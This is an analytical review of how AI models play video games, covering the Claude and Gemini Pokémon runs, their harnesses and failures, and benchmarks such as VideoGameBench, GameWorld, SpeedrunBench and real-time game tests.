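| Human intervention during the run | Repairs problems as they appear | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run |

Human help is the hardest of these to assess. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes Joel Zhang's answer to viewers who called his interventions cheating. He said that they improved Gemini's general reasoning and contained no walkthroughs or instructions for particular challenges. He said the closest thing to a hint was telling the model that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get the Lift Key, because of a bug in the original game.

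The Decoder adds that he sometimes limited Gemini's use of escape items, which take the player straight out of a cave. This gave Gemini some protection from a mistake that earlier Claude models had made repeatedly with a move called Dig. They gave up and left caves, losing their progress on the puzzles inside. Opus 4.7 had similar protection by luck, because it never had a creature that knew Dig. When it found the item that teaches the move, no member of its full team could learn it, and the model later threw the item away.

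Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, David Hershey of Anthropic, who develops the Claude harness, added the zoom tool and a way to save screenshots for later reference, and allowed longer sequences of button presses. By then the harness had also lost the critic model, hints on interpreting the graphics, and some general advice in the prompt. No one has published a run of an older Claude model in the newer harness, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

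The saved screenshots helped in small ways. In Cerulean City, Opus 4.7 walked past the healing centre, which had "Poké" on its sign, because it mistook the blue-roofed building for a shop. After it found the real shop, it went back to its saved screenshot and worked out that the other building was probably the healing centre.

### Steps, hours and single runs

A completed game is good evidence that the model and harness together can complete it, but poor evidence of how reliably they can. If a model finishes in its only attempt, the standard 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even this wide interval assumes that the developer fixed the harness and the stopping point beforehand, and that people would have heard about the run if it had failed.

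Repeating a run is expensive. *Research Notes* put the cost of 50,000 steps with Claude 3.7 at about $1,500, which its author did not want to pay to get through Mt. Moon, an early cave. Ten such runs would cost about $15,000. This expense explains why the streams offer so few repetitions, but it doesn't make a single run more informative.

Comparisons of speed have a further problem. The number of steps in a run is roughly

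steps = total button presses / average presses per step.

Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses in a turn than its predecessors, and could press "A" several times in a row to get through dialogue, so its step count isn't directly comparable with theirs. If a game takes 60,000 presses, a model that makes two per step finishes in 30,000 steps and one that makes six finishes in 10,000, even though both played equally well. One follower of the stream suspected that Opus 4.7 used more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Longer sequences could also hurt a weaker model, which might make more mistakes before looking at the screen again.

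Hours aren't a neutral measure either. Between the two Gemini runs on *Blue*, the number of actions fell by 65%, from about 106,500 to 36,801, but the time fell by only half. This is because each action took about 27 seconds in the first run and 40 in the second. *Gemini 2.5* reports hours to account for the time a model takes to act, but that figure also depends on how fast Google's servers respond. The model, harness and prompt all changed between the runs, so neither measure isolates the effect of any one of them.

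Charts of progress also usually show milestones in a fixed order, which the game does not impose, so they leave out differences in route and backtracking. Gemini's second run went through the Seafoam Islands, a difficult and optional cave, while its first reached the next town by an easier route. Opus 4.7 often entered one dungeon, left to do something else and came back.

The race between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro avoids several of these problems because both models played the same game in the same period. The twelve-badge gap is large enough to reasonably conclude that the newer model had an advantage, but one run each is too few to estimate how big it was.

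### Where the models got stuck

The streams are most useful for studying failures, because the written reasoning often shows the assumptions behind the model's mistakes. Some failures can be classed fairly clearly as problems of perception, planning or persistence, but the longest involved more than one of these.

Some errors were perceptual. Opus 4.7 mistook a locked door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out how to use the key it had. It gave up and solved the problem on a later visit. In the Rocket Hideout, it could tell which way the floor arrows pointed only after zooming in.

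The model also made mistakes when it had all the information it needed. In its second run, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed seven tries to beat the Elite Four and the Champion. After several defeats, it walked back through Victory Road and spent hours solving the puzzles again, although it could have flown directly to the end. Gemini also made worse choices when its team was low on health, a pattern from Google's report that PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* highlights. Opus 4.7 did better in the final battles. After narrowly losing to the Champion, it bought healing items and won within a few tries.

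Opus 4.5 got stuck in Silph Co. through a combination of errors in perception, judgment and note-taking. Progress there depends on a Card Key lying on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. The model often missed the key, even though the harness put a small text label on such objects. When it did notice the key, it tended to dismiss it as an unimportant character. It also treated items on the ground as worthless, though the game puts essential items there. Its notes were too poor to keep track of the building's many floors, so it searched the same ones repeatedly for weeks. It eventually picked up the key on one of these searches, for no reason that viewers could identify.

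The 112,000 steps Opus 4.5 spent in the Cinnabar Mansion have more to do with planning and notes. Switches in the mansion open some barriers and close others, and the player has to work out which. Opus 4.5 could not connect its switch presses with the barriers that moved, and it wrote wrong conclusions into its notes and then relied on them. A false note can do more damage than a missing one because nothing marks it as needing to be checked. Opus 4.5 eventually found the key but showed little sign of having understood how the mansion worked.

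Opus 4.5's notes worked well in the Safari Zone, where it searched systematically and recorded where it had been. It walked past an item it had mentioned earlier and needed for the move Strength, but much later it used its notes to go back and get it quickly. The difference between the two places suggests that Opus 4.5 could keep useful notes about locations but had much more trouble with a rule it had to infer from its own actions.

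Gemini's main problem with persistence was that it tended to repeat itself. *Gemini 2.5* reports that when the model's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, though the report acknowledges that this observation is anecdotal. It shows why a harness may do better to summarise old events than to keep them all. Joel Zhang's harness summarised them about every 100 actions. Gemini did, however, pursue distant goals for hundreds of hours, including collecting the special moves that a player needs to cross water or clear obstacles.

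Later Claude models switched approaches sooner when they were stuck. This helped within puzzles but could waste time elsewhere, because Opus 4.7 also abandoned dungeons it was able to finish. When it ran into difficulty in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get Flash, a move that lights up the tunnel. Flash would help a human player, but it did not help Opus 4.7 because the harness already highlighted every tile it could walk on. Besides being willing to change course, a player has to judge whether an approach has failed or just needs more time.

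According to Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5, being able to write and reread notes in files improved the model's performance in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Better use of notes may be part of the reason Fable 5 could finish *FireRed* with so little help, though nobody has tested this.

### Did Claude fail to see the switches?

The floor switches in Victory Road stopped both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and people who followed the stream disagree about why. Each switch is a round mark on a single tile, and the player has to push a boulder onto it to open the way.

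According to one account, the models could not see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach, which would have been unnecessary if it had known where the switch was. Later puzzles had more possible positions, so this method stopped working, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had advertised as having better vision, could see the switches without using the zoom tool. It then finished the game, although it was not dramatically better than Opus 4.6 in other respects.

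A close follower of the stream objected that Opus 4.6, and probably Opus 4.5 as well, could see that the tile looked different. Opus 4.6 described it several times. It usually took the mark for an item, which it then ignored, or for "floor decoration". Occasionally it suggested that the mark might be a switch, and sometimes it deliberately pushed the boulder there. It once wrote a note on what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. By this account, the model had the visual information it needed but failed to infer from it that the one tile unlike the others was the obvious candidate for where to put the boulder.

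The written descriptions are strong evidence that Opus 4.6 saw the switches at least sometimes, but they don't show that it saw them reliably. A model that detects the mark in one screenshot out of five would produce the same mixture of good guesses and blind searching, and might reasonably not rely on what it had seen. The objection also leaves some role for visual memory, since a child at this point in the game would remember what an item looks like and would not confuse it with a switch.

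Opus 4.7's success doesn't show which change was responsible, because the model, its tools and the number of button presses per turn all changed together. Seeing the screen was also not enough to solve every puzzle quickly. In one, the model's notes and saved screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

Researchers could separate the two explanations with a cheaper experiment, in which they show the older models a few hundred still images of Victory Road and ask which floor tile looks different from the rest. If the models nearly always picked out the switch, they failed in the game because of their reasoning, whereas if they mostly missed it, they failed because they could not see it. Watching more of the stream would not settle the question, because no one controls which parts of the screen the model comments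 on.

### Jev and *World of Warcraft*

Two demonstrations from the autumn of 2026 drew attention as further examples of AI playing famous games, but neither tests what an agent can do from the screen.

In September Christian Mathiesen, a developer at the software company Frigade, had Jev, an AI decision model rather than a language model, play *Red*. The software around Jev reads the game's memory, finds routes and lists possible choices. Jev gives each choice a probability and picks one. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev reached the Hall of Fame in under a week, and that the language model Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Mathiesen's page for the project, says that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide".

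Jev's speed therefore can't be fairly compared with that of Claude, which spent months on the same game. The software located the character on the screen and identified which tiles were walls, and Jev only had to choose from the actions offered. Jev also relied on the guide and on Opus 5 for some of the planning.

The other demonstration used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the online role-playing game *World of Warcraft*. In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026), the model completes the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. It played on a private server through an open-source program called agent-wow. It read network packets, the small units of data the server sends to update a player's computer on what is happening in the game, and never received an image.

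*AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language report, describes how GPT-6 Astra completed the orc area of *World of Warcraft* by reading network packets instead of the screen. Astra wrote a module that captured 28 types of server message, and code that turned them into a model of the surrounding world. It took the details of each quest, such as who gives it and where the enemies appear, from the server's database files. It had no tool for planning routes, so it built one that loaded the server's navigation maps and calculated paths through them.

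This is impressive as a demonstration of programming and planning. 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, adds that Astra sold unwanted items and switched to better weapons as it found them. Before entering the last cave, it learned new skills from a trainer and accepted both of the cave's quests so that it would need only one trip. Its prompt did not tell it to do this. *World of Warcraft* keeps running while the player thinks, so this was real-time play from game data, like AlphaStar's *StarCraft II* matches. Astra's opponents, however, were the weak creatures of a beginners' area.

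The database files gave Astra information a human player cannot see, including the location of enemies not yet in view. They also led it to walk through a wall, which no one looking at the screen would have done. In a few places, the navigation maps wrongly marked walls as passable, and the server did not stop characters from going through them.

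## Benchmarks on published commercial games

A benchmark fixes the games, the input, the harness and the scoring in advance, so it is a better basis for comparing models than the Pokémon streams. Zhang and colleagues released VideoGameBench in May 2025, and nearly every model they tested scored zero on nearly every game. Two benchmarks from 2026 produced more informative scores. GameWorld uses short tasks in browser games, and SpeedrunBench measures how fast an agent reaches a goal.

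### The games and rules of VideoGameBench

VideoGameBench consists of 23 games, most of them from the 1990s, which run in emulators of the Game Boy, the Game Boy Color and MS-DOS computers. Thirteen form a development set, on which researchers can try out their agents. The other ten are the test set. Seven of these are public:

- *Doom II*, a shooter
- *Kirby's Dream Land*, a platform game
- *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*, an adventure
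- *Pokémon Crystal*, a role-playing game
- *Civilization*, a turn-based strategy game
- *The Need for Speed*, a racing game
- *The Incredible Machine*, a puzzle game about building contraptions

The last three games are kept secret on a private server to test whether an agent can cope with a game its developers could not prepare it for.

The agent receives raw frames, a description of the goal and controls, and any notes it has kept. The rules forbid visual overlays (such as a grid of walkable tiles), game-memory data, text that another program has extracted from the screen, and human help during a run. The game keeps running while the model computes its next action, except in VideoGameBench Lite, which pauses it and covers *Doom II*, *Kirby's Dream Land* and *Zelda* from the test set.

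The prompts give more help than the rules suggest. The *Doom II* prompt describes what the enemies look like and says that an enemy that isn't moving is probably dead and that 14 presses of a turn key turn the player 90 degrees. The *Kirby's Dream Land* prompt advises the player to keep heading right.

Some of the instructions were also wrong. According to the *Pokémon Crystal* prompt, the model will start in Pallet Town and choose between Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle. That is how *Red* and *Blue* begin, but the log of GPT-4o's run in *Crystal* shows it receiving Cyndaquil. The prompt for MS-DOS games describes a red grid with coordinates to help the model aim the mouse, but the screen had no such grid, a mistake Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. These errors may have hurt the models' performance, but they can't explain most of the failures, since models did just as badly in *Zelda*,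 where neither error applied.

### From a walkthrough video to a score

Few of these games display a running total of how much the player has completed, so Zhang and colleagues measure progress by comparing the agent's screen with a video of someone finishing the game:

1. They choose checkpoint images from a YouTube walkthrough, such as the screen at the end of a level, and record the time *t* at which each appears.
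2. A program turns each image into a perceptual hash, a string of bits that changes little when the image changes little. One common method shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey cells and writes 1 for each cell that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest, which gives 64 bits.
3. During the agent's run, the program computes the same kind of hash for every frame the emulator produces.
4. It counts the positions at which the two strings differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. By default, a distance below 12 counts as reaching the checkpoint. For *Kirby's Dream Land* the limit is stricter, between 6 and 8.
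5. The score for the game is *t* / *T*, where *t* belongs to the furthest checkpoint reached and *T* is the length of the walkthrough.

The overall score is the average over all games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, reached the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land*, worth 4.8%, and scored zero on the other nine games, so its overall score is 4.8 / 10 = 0.48%. In the paused version, where the game waits for the model, it again reached only that checkpoint, but its score was higher (4.8 / 3 = 1.6%) because the average covers three games instead of ten.

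This method makes it easy to add a game, because it needs only a video, not access to the game's memory. But it can miss real progress. In *The Incredible Machine*, a tiny picture of a textbook marks a completed level, but it barely affects a hash of the whole screen. A health bar that differs from the one in the video can also prevent a match. The method also relies on every player passing the same points in the same order, which is reasonable for *Pokémon* but not for *Civilization*, which has no set route to victory.

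### Forty-eight zeros out of fifty

The table gives the scores as percentages of each game completed.

| Model | *Kirby's Dream Land* | *Pokémon Crystal* | Other eight games | Overall | *Kirby's Dream Land*, paused | Lite overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
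| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is five times GPT-4o's, but each reached exactly one checkpoint. The scores differ because the walkthrough videos differ in length. The *Kirby's Dream Land* video lasts about 19 minutes and shows the first checkpoint after less than one. The *Crystal* video lasts more than eleven hours, so GPT-4o's 0.9% corresponds to about six minutes of skilled play, compared with less than one minute for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

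Each model played each game once. Zhang and colleagues later ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on three of the games to see how much its results varied. It never reached a checkpoint in *Doom II* or *The Incredible Machine*, and it reached the one in *Kirby's Dream Land* four times out of five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more runs would not have changed the results much. This is true of the general picture but not of the ranking, because a single run of *Kirby's Dream Land* would miss the checkpoint about one time in five, and Gemini would then have scored 0 and finished behind GPT-4o. Scores this close to zero can't be used to rank models. AtariBench addresses this problem by checking whether its scores separate the models.

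Runs that scored 0 also differed greatly from one another. The official limit on playing time is 20 times the length of the walkthrough, and the rules let an agent start again after losing. To save money, Zhang and colleagues ended runs much sooner. They stopped when the agent lost all its lives, saw the same screen for more than 100 steps, or spent $30 (about 2,000 steps) without reaching a new checkpoint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the full $30 on *Civilization* and GPT-4o's attempt at *Doom II* cost 17 cents, but both scored 0. Stopping early also makes the published results a weak test of persistence, because a player who loses a life in a platform game is expected to try again.

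The secret games also don't help determine whether contamination affected the scores. The models scored 0 on all three secret games, but also on nearly all the public ones. If they had done well on the public games and badly on the secret ones, memorised game knowledge would have been a likely reason.

### Slow responses were not the only problem

Zhang and colleagues call the models' response time a major limitation and write that every model did considerably better in the paused version. The scores support this for two of the five models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land* only in the paused version. The evidence is weak because these were single runs at a checkpoint that even Gemini sometimes missed. No model reached a checkpoint in *Doom II* or *Zelda*, even with the pause. Three of the public test games, *Civilization*, *The Incredible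 Machine* and *Crystal*, don't require quick reactions. The only progress any model made in them was GPT-4o's six minutes in *Crystal*.

Zhang and colleagues wrote three practice games to look for simpler causes. Each game has ten targets or levels and a limit of 250 actions. In the first, the model clicks on green circles that appear one at a time. In the second, it drags a circle along a line, and in the third, it steers a square through mazes that each take fewer than ten moves. The table shows how many of the ten each model completed.

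| Model | Clicking | Dragging | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These results are easier to interpret than those of the full games. Each circle stays in place until the model clicks on it, so a slow response does no harm. Moving the mouse and clicking are separate actions, which leaves 125 clicks. Each circle covers about 2% of the window, so a program clicking at random would hit two or three on average. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore did no better than chance at pointing to a large green circle. A model that can't do this is unlikely to succeed at *The Incredible Machine*, where the player drags parts into precise positions, even if it plans well. The only dragging level that any model completed was a straight horizontal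 line.

One team member completed all the practice games using the same frames and written commands as the models, and team members also passed the first checkpoints of *Kirby's Dream Land* and *Doom II* this way, so the interface itself was not the obstacle. Reaching the first checkpoint in *Doom II* takes two turns down a hallway, and a team member with no experience of the game finished the level in under 20 seconds.

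Based on the logs, movement and note-keeping also seem to have caused trouble. All five models, not only Llama 4 Maverick, kept pressing "down" in the first room of *Zelda* wherever the hero was standing. GPT-4o had a similar problem in *Crystal*. After getting its first creature, it was supposed to leave a laboratory and run an errand, and its notes listed the errand, the route and the items it had received. By step 698 it was stuck at the exit. It then replaced the whole list with reminders about lining itself up with the doorway, so it would have had no notes on where to go even if it had got out.

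These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025, which had to fit their reasoning and action into 1,024 tokens per step, or 2,048 for the Gemini models. About a year later, Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots (see the previous section). Anthropic did not use VideoGameBench's harness, and the benchmark's game is *Crystal* rather than *FireRed*, but the two games are similar enough that the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do in a slow role-playing game.

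### GameWorld

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets shorter tasks so that agents don't score zero on most of them. The benchmark has 34 browser games with five tasks each, 170 in all. The games include *Pac-Man*, *Tetris*, *Minesweeper*, *Flappy Bird*, *Temple Run 2*, the early shooter *Wolfenstein 3D* and a clone of *Minecraft*. The agent gets a screenshot, the rules, the controls, its task and a record of its latest turns. The game pauses while the model chooses an action, then runs for a fixed time as the action is carried out, usually 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Each task ends after 100 actions.

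GameWorld takes its scores from the game's internal state instead of comparing images. A small piece of added code passes the evaluator exact values such as points, coins, lives or coordinates, which the agent never sees. If *b* is the value at the start, τ the target and *q*_max the best value during the run, then

progress = (*q*_max − *b*) / (τ − *b*), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

If an agent must collect 20 coins and never holds more than 5, its progress score is 25%. The task counts as a success only at 100%. If the agent loses, the game restarts and the agent continues with its remaining actions, keeping its best result.

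Ouyang and colleagues tested two ways of controlling the game. Computer-use agents send raw keyboard and mouse commands, while the other agents choose named actions such as "jump" or "move left", which a fixed program translates into key presses. Thirteen models, some tested both ways, produced 18 sets of results. The table shows the best and some of the weakest, along with two human players.

| Player | Control | Tasks completed | Average progress |
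|---|---|---|---|
| Human who had practised | Keyboard and mouse | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| Human new to the games | Keyboard and mouse | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Named actions | 21.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Named actions | 20.6% | 40.6% |
| Seed-1.8 | Keyboard and mouse | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Named actions | 20.6% | 39.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Keyboard and mouse | 12.4% | 31.1% |
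| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Named actions | 12.4% | 30.6% |

The human players, two graduate students in computer science, also had 100 key presses or clicks per task. Two people are a rough standard, but the gap is large, with the novice completing 94 tasks and the best model 36.

For the five models tested with both methods of control, average progress differed by no more than two percentage points between the methods. Working out which key performs an action, such as jumping, was therefore evidently not what limited these models.

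GameWorld's scores are also much more repeatable than VideoGameBench's. Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of two Qwen models under both kinds of control, and the standard deviation of average progress was about one percentage point or less. The eleven-point gap between the best and worst models is therefore real, but the 1.3-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance.

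The meaning of a 30% progress score is less clear. The main results list no random player for comparison, and a weak player seems to get a good part of that score almost automatically. Over the ten repeated runs, the larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one (30.1% to 30.4% against 30.7% to 30.9%), despite having nearly eight times as many parameters. In the eight "runner" games, where the character keeps moving and has to avoid obstacles, all 18 sets of results fall between 10 and 13 completed tasks out of 40. A small open model and a leading commercial one do almost equally well, probably because some tasks are easy for all the models and the rest are too hard for any. GameWorld may therefore have a version of the near-zero problem that is hidden because even the weakest players score above zero.

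The models differ much more on the puzzle games, completing between 1 and 10 of 35 tasks. These games include *2048*, *Minesweeper* and *Wordle*, in which the player reasons about a board or word that doesn't move. Much of the difference between strong and weak models therefore comes from the games most like a text benchmark.

When Ouyang and colleagues grouped the games by the main skill they require, progress was highest for rule-based strategy and fast reactions. It was lowest for open-ended games and, more surprisingly, for basic control and timing. The last group includes games such as *Breakout* and *Stack*, where the player drops a moving block onto a tower at the right moment. The model has to judge from still images where the block will be when its action takes effect, even though these games need almost no planning and the pause gives it unlimited time to examine the picture.

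Showing the larger Qwen model more of its past turns did not help much. When Ouyang and colleagues let it see two past turns instead of none, its progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with keyboard and mouse. Each step also took over 50% longer. They suggest that a list of past clicks and key presses is hard to interpret without knowing what each was for. The benchmark also tests memory very little, since 100 actions cover less than a minute of play.

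Every model in these results now has a stronger successor. After training on adapted web games, Game2Player reached 53.1%, higher than every VLM in the table but lower than the human novice.

### Higher scores without the pause

GameWorld-RT is a version of GameWorld in which the game keeps running while the model thinks. The two Qwen models scored slightly higher in it than in the paused version, although one would expect real-time play to lower scores. The table compares their averages over ten paused runs with their real-time results.

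| Model and control | Seconds per step, real time | Progress, paused | Progress, real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, keyboard and mouse | 2.4 | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, named actions | 3.4 | 30.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, keyboard and mouse | 6.2 | 30.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, named actions | 6.4 | 30.1% | 34.0% |

The limit of 100 actions explains this. With the pause, 100 actions last between 20 and 50 seconds of game time. Without it, a model that takes 6.2 seconds per step plays for more than ten minutes. That gives it far more time to collect points, and extra attempts can't lower its score because only its best moment counts. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions for this reason. The results show that these models do badly under a running clock, but not how much the clock hurts their performance. Measuring that requires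 equal game time in both versions or slowing the clock in controlled steps.

### SpeedrunBench

Once several models can finish a game, completion no longer distinguishes them, so *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) measures speed instead. In speedrunning, players compete to finish a game or a level as fast as possible, and their records set a human standard that is very hard to reach. The benchmark has nine games, including *Super Mario Land*, *Mario Kart 64*, *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, and *Civilization*. It also includes free, open-source counterparts of some of them. The score is the number of game frames an agent needs to reach a goal, such as the end of the first level or the first gym badge.

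What the agents may see and do depends on the setting:

- **Online.** The agent sees screenshots and chooses its next action, or a short series of actions, while the game runs.
- **Offline from scratch.** The agent writes a complete list of button presses, frame by frame. The benchmark plays the list and reports whether it reached the goal, how many frames it took or how far it got. The agent then revises the list, normally 200 times.
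- **Offline with a seed.** The same, except that the agent starts from a slow run that already works.

The offline settings don't require vision, so language models that can't process images can take part. These settings work because the same key or button presses always produce the same result, as in the first phase of Go-Explore. A good offline score is evidence of planning and trial and error, but not of the ability to play from the screen.

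Online, three models won the first badge in *Pokémon*, which is 13 milestones into the game. The human record is about 40,435 frames, or eleven minutes.

| Model | Frames to the first badge | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 11.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Stalled near the start | – |

A test that scored only whether the model won the badge would have rated the first three equal. But the differences in their frame counts may partly reflect chance, because a wrong turn in a single run of *Pokémon* can add thousands of frames. GPT-5.6 Sol also finished the first level of *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game in the style of *Super Mario*, in 9,498 frames, more than five times as many as the record.

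Fujinuma and colleagues gave that slow run to other models as a seed in the offline setting. No model shortened it by more than 12%, and five of six did far better without it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, needed 1,918 frames from scratch and 9,428 with the seed. When the models could test up to 200 versions of their list before submitting one, the seed no longer held them back, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got down to 1,847 frames, within 7% of the record. In *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after trying 220,000 lists over about 114 hours.

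The benchmark's headline result is that the best agent takes, on average, more than twice as long as the record. This average uses only offline runs, so it doesn't measure how well agents play from pixels. For *Pokémon*, it mostly reflects the starting playthrough, because every offline run started from Opus 5's online playthrough and no model improved on it by more than 1%. All of these runs ended at about 395% of the record time.

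In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol removed three frames from a complete 18,834-frame run of *Super Mario Bros.* that was already nearly optimal. That run dates from 2003 and people have since published faster ones, so the model may have reused known tricks instead of discovering them itself.

Fujinuma and colleagues also looked for signs of contamination by comparing *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, an open-source game of the same type that far fewer people have written about. Ten models tried to speed up a seed run in each game. All ten improved the *Pokémon* run at least slightly, but four never submitted a list that reached the first gym in *Tuxemon*. The models' rankings in the two games were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.18), which Fujinuma and colleagues consider consistent with *Pokémon* being in the training data. This is weak evidence. No model improved the *Pokémon* run by more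 than 1%, so the ranking there may be largely chance, which would also explain the low correlation. The two games also started from different seeds and may differ in difficulty.

### What earns points, and who has left the floor

An agent can do well on one of these benchmarks without the abilities that another requires, as the table shows.

| Benchmark | What the agent sees | Clock | What raises the score | Room for persistence |
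|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGameBench | Raw frames | Running | Getting further through a whole game | Large in principle, but the published runs ended early |
| VideoGameBench Lite | Raw frames | Paused | The same | The same |
| GameWorld | Screenshots | Paused | A better best moment on a short task | Little, with 100 actions |
| GameWorld-RT | Screenshots | Running | The same, with more game time for slower models | Little |
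| SpeedrunBench, online | Screenshots | Running | Reaching a goal in fewer frames | Large in *Pokémon*, small in a single platform level |
| SpeedrunBench, offline | Results of earlier attempts | None during planning | The same | Large, but for revising a plan |

In slow games, 2026 models clearly no longer score near zero. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reach a checkpoint six minutes into *Crystal* without a special harness. Three of the models that Fujinuma and colleagues tested online reached the first badge of a very similar game, and Fable 5 finished such a game. The improvement is too large to dismiss, although some of it may be due to differences between the harnesses.

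The evidence for fast games is thinner. GameWorld's main results come from paused play, and the two models that Ouyang and colleagues tested in real time were among the weakest even in paused play. GPT-5.6 Sol's *SuperTux* run shows that a recent VLM can finish one platform level from the screen, though more slowly than most children would. The scores of zero in *Doom II* and *The Need for Speed* are from early 2025, but one finished level of a different game isn't enough to show that newer models would do better on them.

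## Experiments that pause, slow or run the game clock

According to Aggarwal and Welleck, current AI agents often take more than ten seconds to choose a single action. In that time, a game that draws 30 frames a second advances at least 300 frames, compared with seven or eight for a person who reacts in a quarter of a second.

The model's response time is only part of the action age. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately because many games accept a move only at fixed moments. In one of the paper's games of *Snake*, the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. The model correctly saw that turning left was safe, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake had moved one square further down, and the turn ran it into a deadly obstacle.

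### Why live scores mix speed and judgement

An agent can do badly while the game clock runs because it chooses bad actions or because it chooses good ones too late. Pan and colleagues built the RealtimeBench benchmark to compare the same agents with the game paused while they compute and with it running. It has 180 tasks in six types of game, including versions of *Super Mario*, *Snake* and *Tetris*, and rates progress from 0 to 100. The agent reads a text description of the game's state, so the benchmark does not test vision. If the game is not paused, the agent's previous command stays in effect while it computes the next one.

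GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response, and Jev, the decision model that played *Pokémon Red*, took about half a second. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types of game. When the same models played without pauses, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 and Jev averaged 13.51.

A small decision model called Open-Jev-2B responded in 0.41 seconds but averaged only 1.65, so answering quickly was not enough to do well. No model averaged more than 16.62.

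Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of results in *StarCraft II*, one of the 12 commercial games in their benchmark, *Orak*. The benchmark normally pauses this game, but in one experiment they let it run. The table shows how often each model beat the game's built-in opponent.

| Model | Seconds per response | Hard opponent, paused | Hard opponent, live | Easy opponent, paused | Easy opponent, live |
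|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6 | 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini, the fastest model, lost every live match against the easy opponent, while GPT-4o won all of its matches despite being slower. GPT-4o-mini was also the weakest player with the pause, so its decisions were probably too poor for its speed to help. A model can win even when it takes 27 seconds per decision because it reads the game state as text and gives broad orders, such as training a unit or constructing a building. The models are old, and the scores in *Orak* are averages of only 3 to 20 trials.

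*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) reports that in the fighting game *Street Fighter*, agents with 20% shorter response times consistently beat slower ones. But in MidlineClash, a two-player game in *OmniGameArena* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest average win rate (60%) even though it took about 16 seconds per decision, compared with 4 to 7 for the other models.

A single score from a game running in real time can't show whether a model is too slow or makes poor decisions. Researchers can find out by running the same task at different speeds. VideoGameBench Lite and GameWorld's unpaused variant each offer one such comparison, but models scored close to zero in the VideoGameBench comparison and got unequal amounts of game time in the GameWorld one.

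### One hundred minigames at five speeds

Gym-Anything-RT, which Aggarwal and Welleck published in October 2026, was designed for this comparison. It has 100 small games that the agent sees only as screenshots and plays by mouse and keyboard. In Rotating On-Screen Keyboard, for example, the agent must click out an eight-character code on a keyboard of 32 small keys that turns irregularly in three dimensions, so a key may have moved by the time the click arrives.

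AI coding agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, built the minigames as follows:

1. One agent searches research papers, puzzles, online videos and other sources for ideas.
2. Another writes the minigame as a program. It also writes a solver, which reads the game's hidden state and plays through the same mouse and keyboard controls as the agent under test. If the solver wins, the task is possible and the scoring works.
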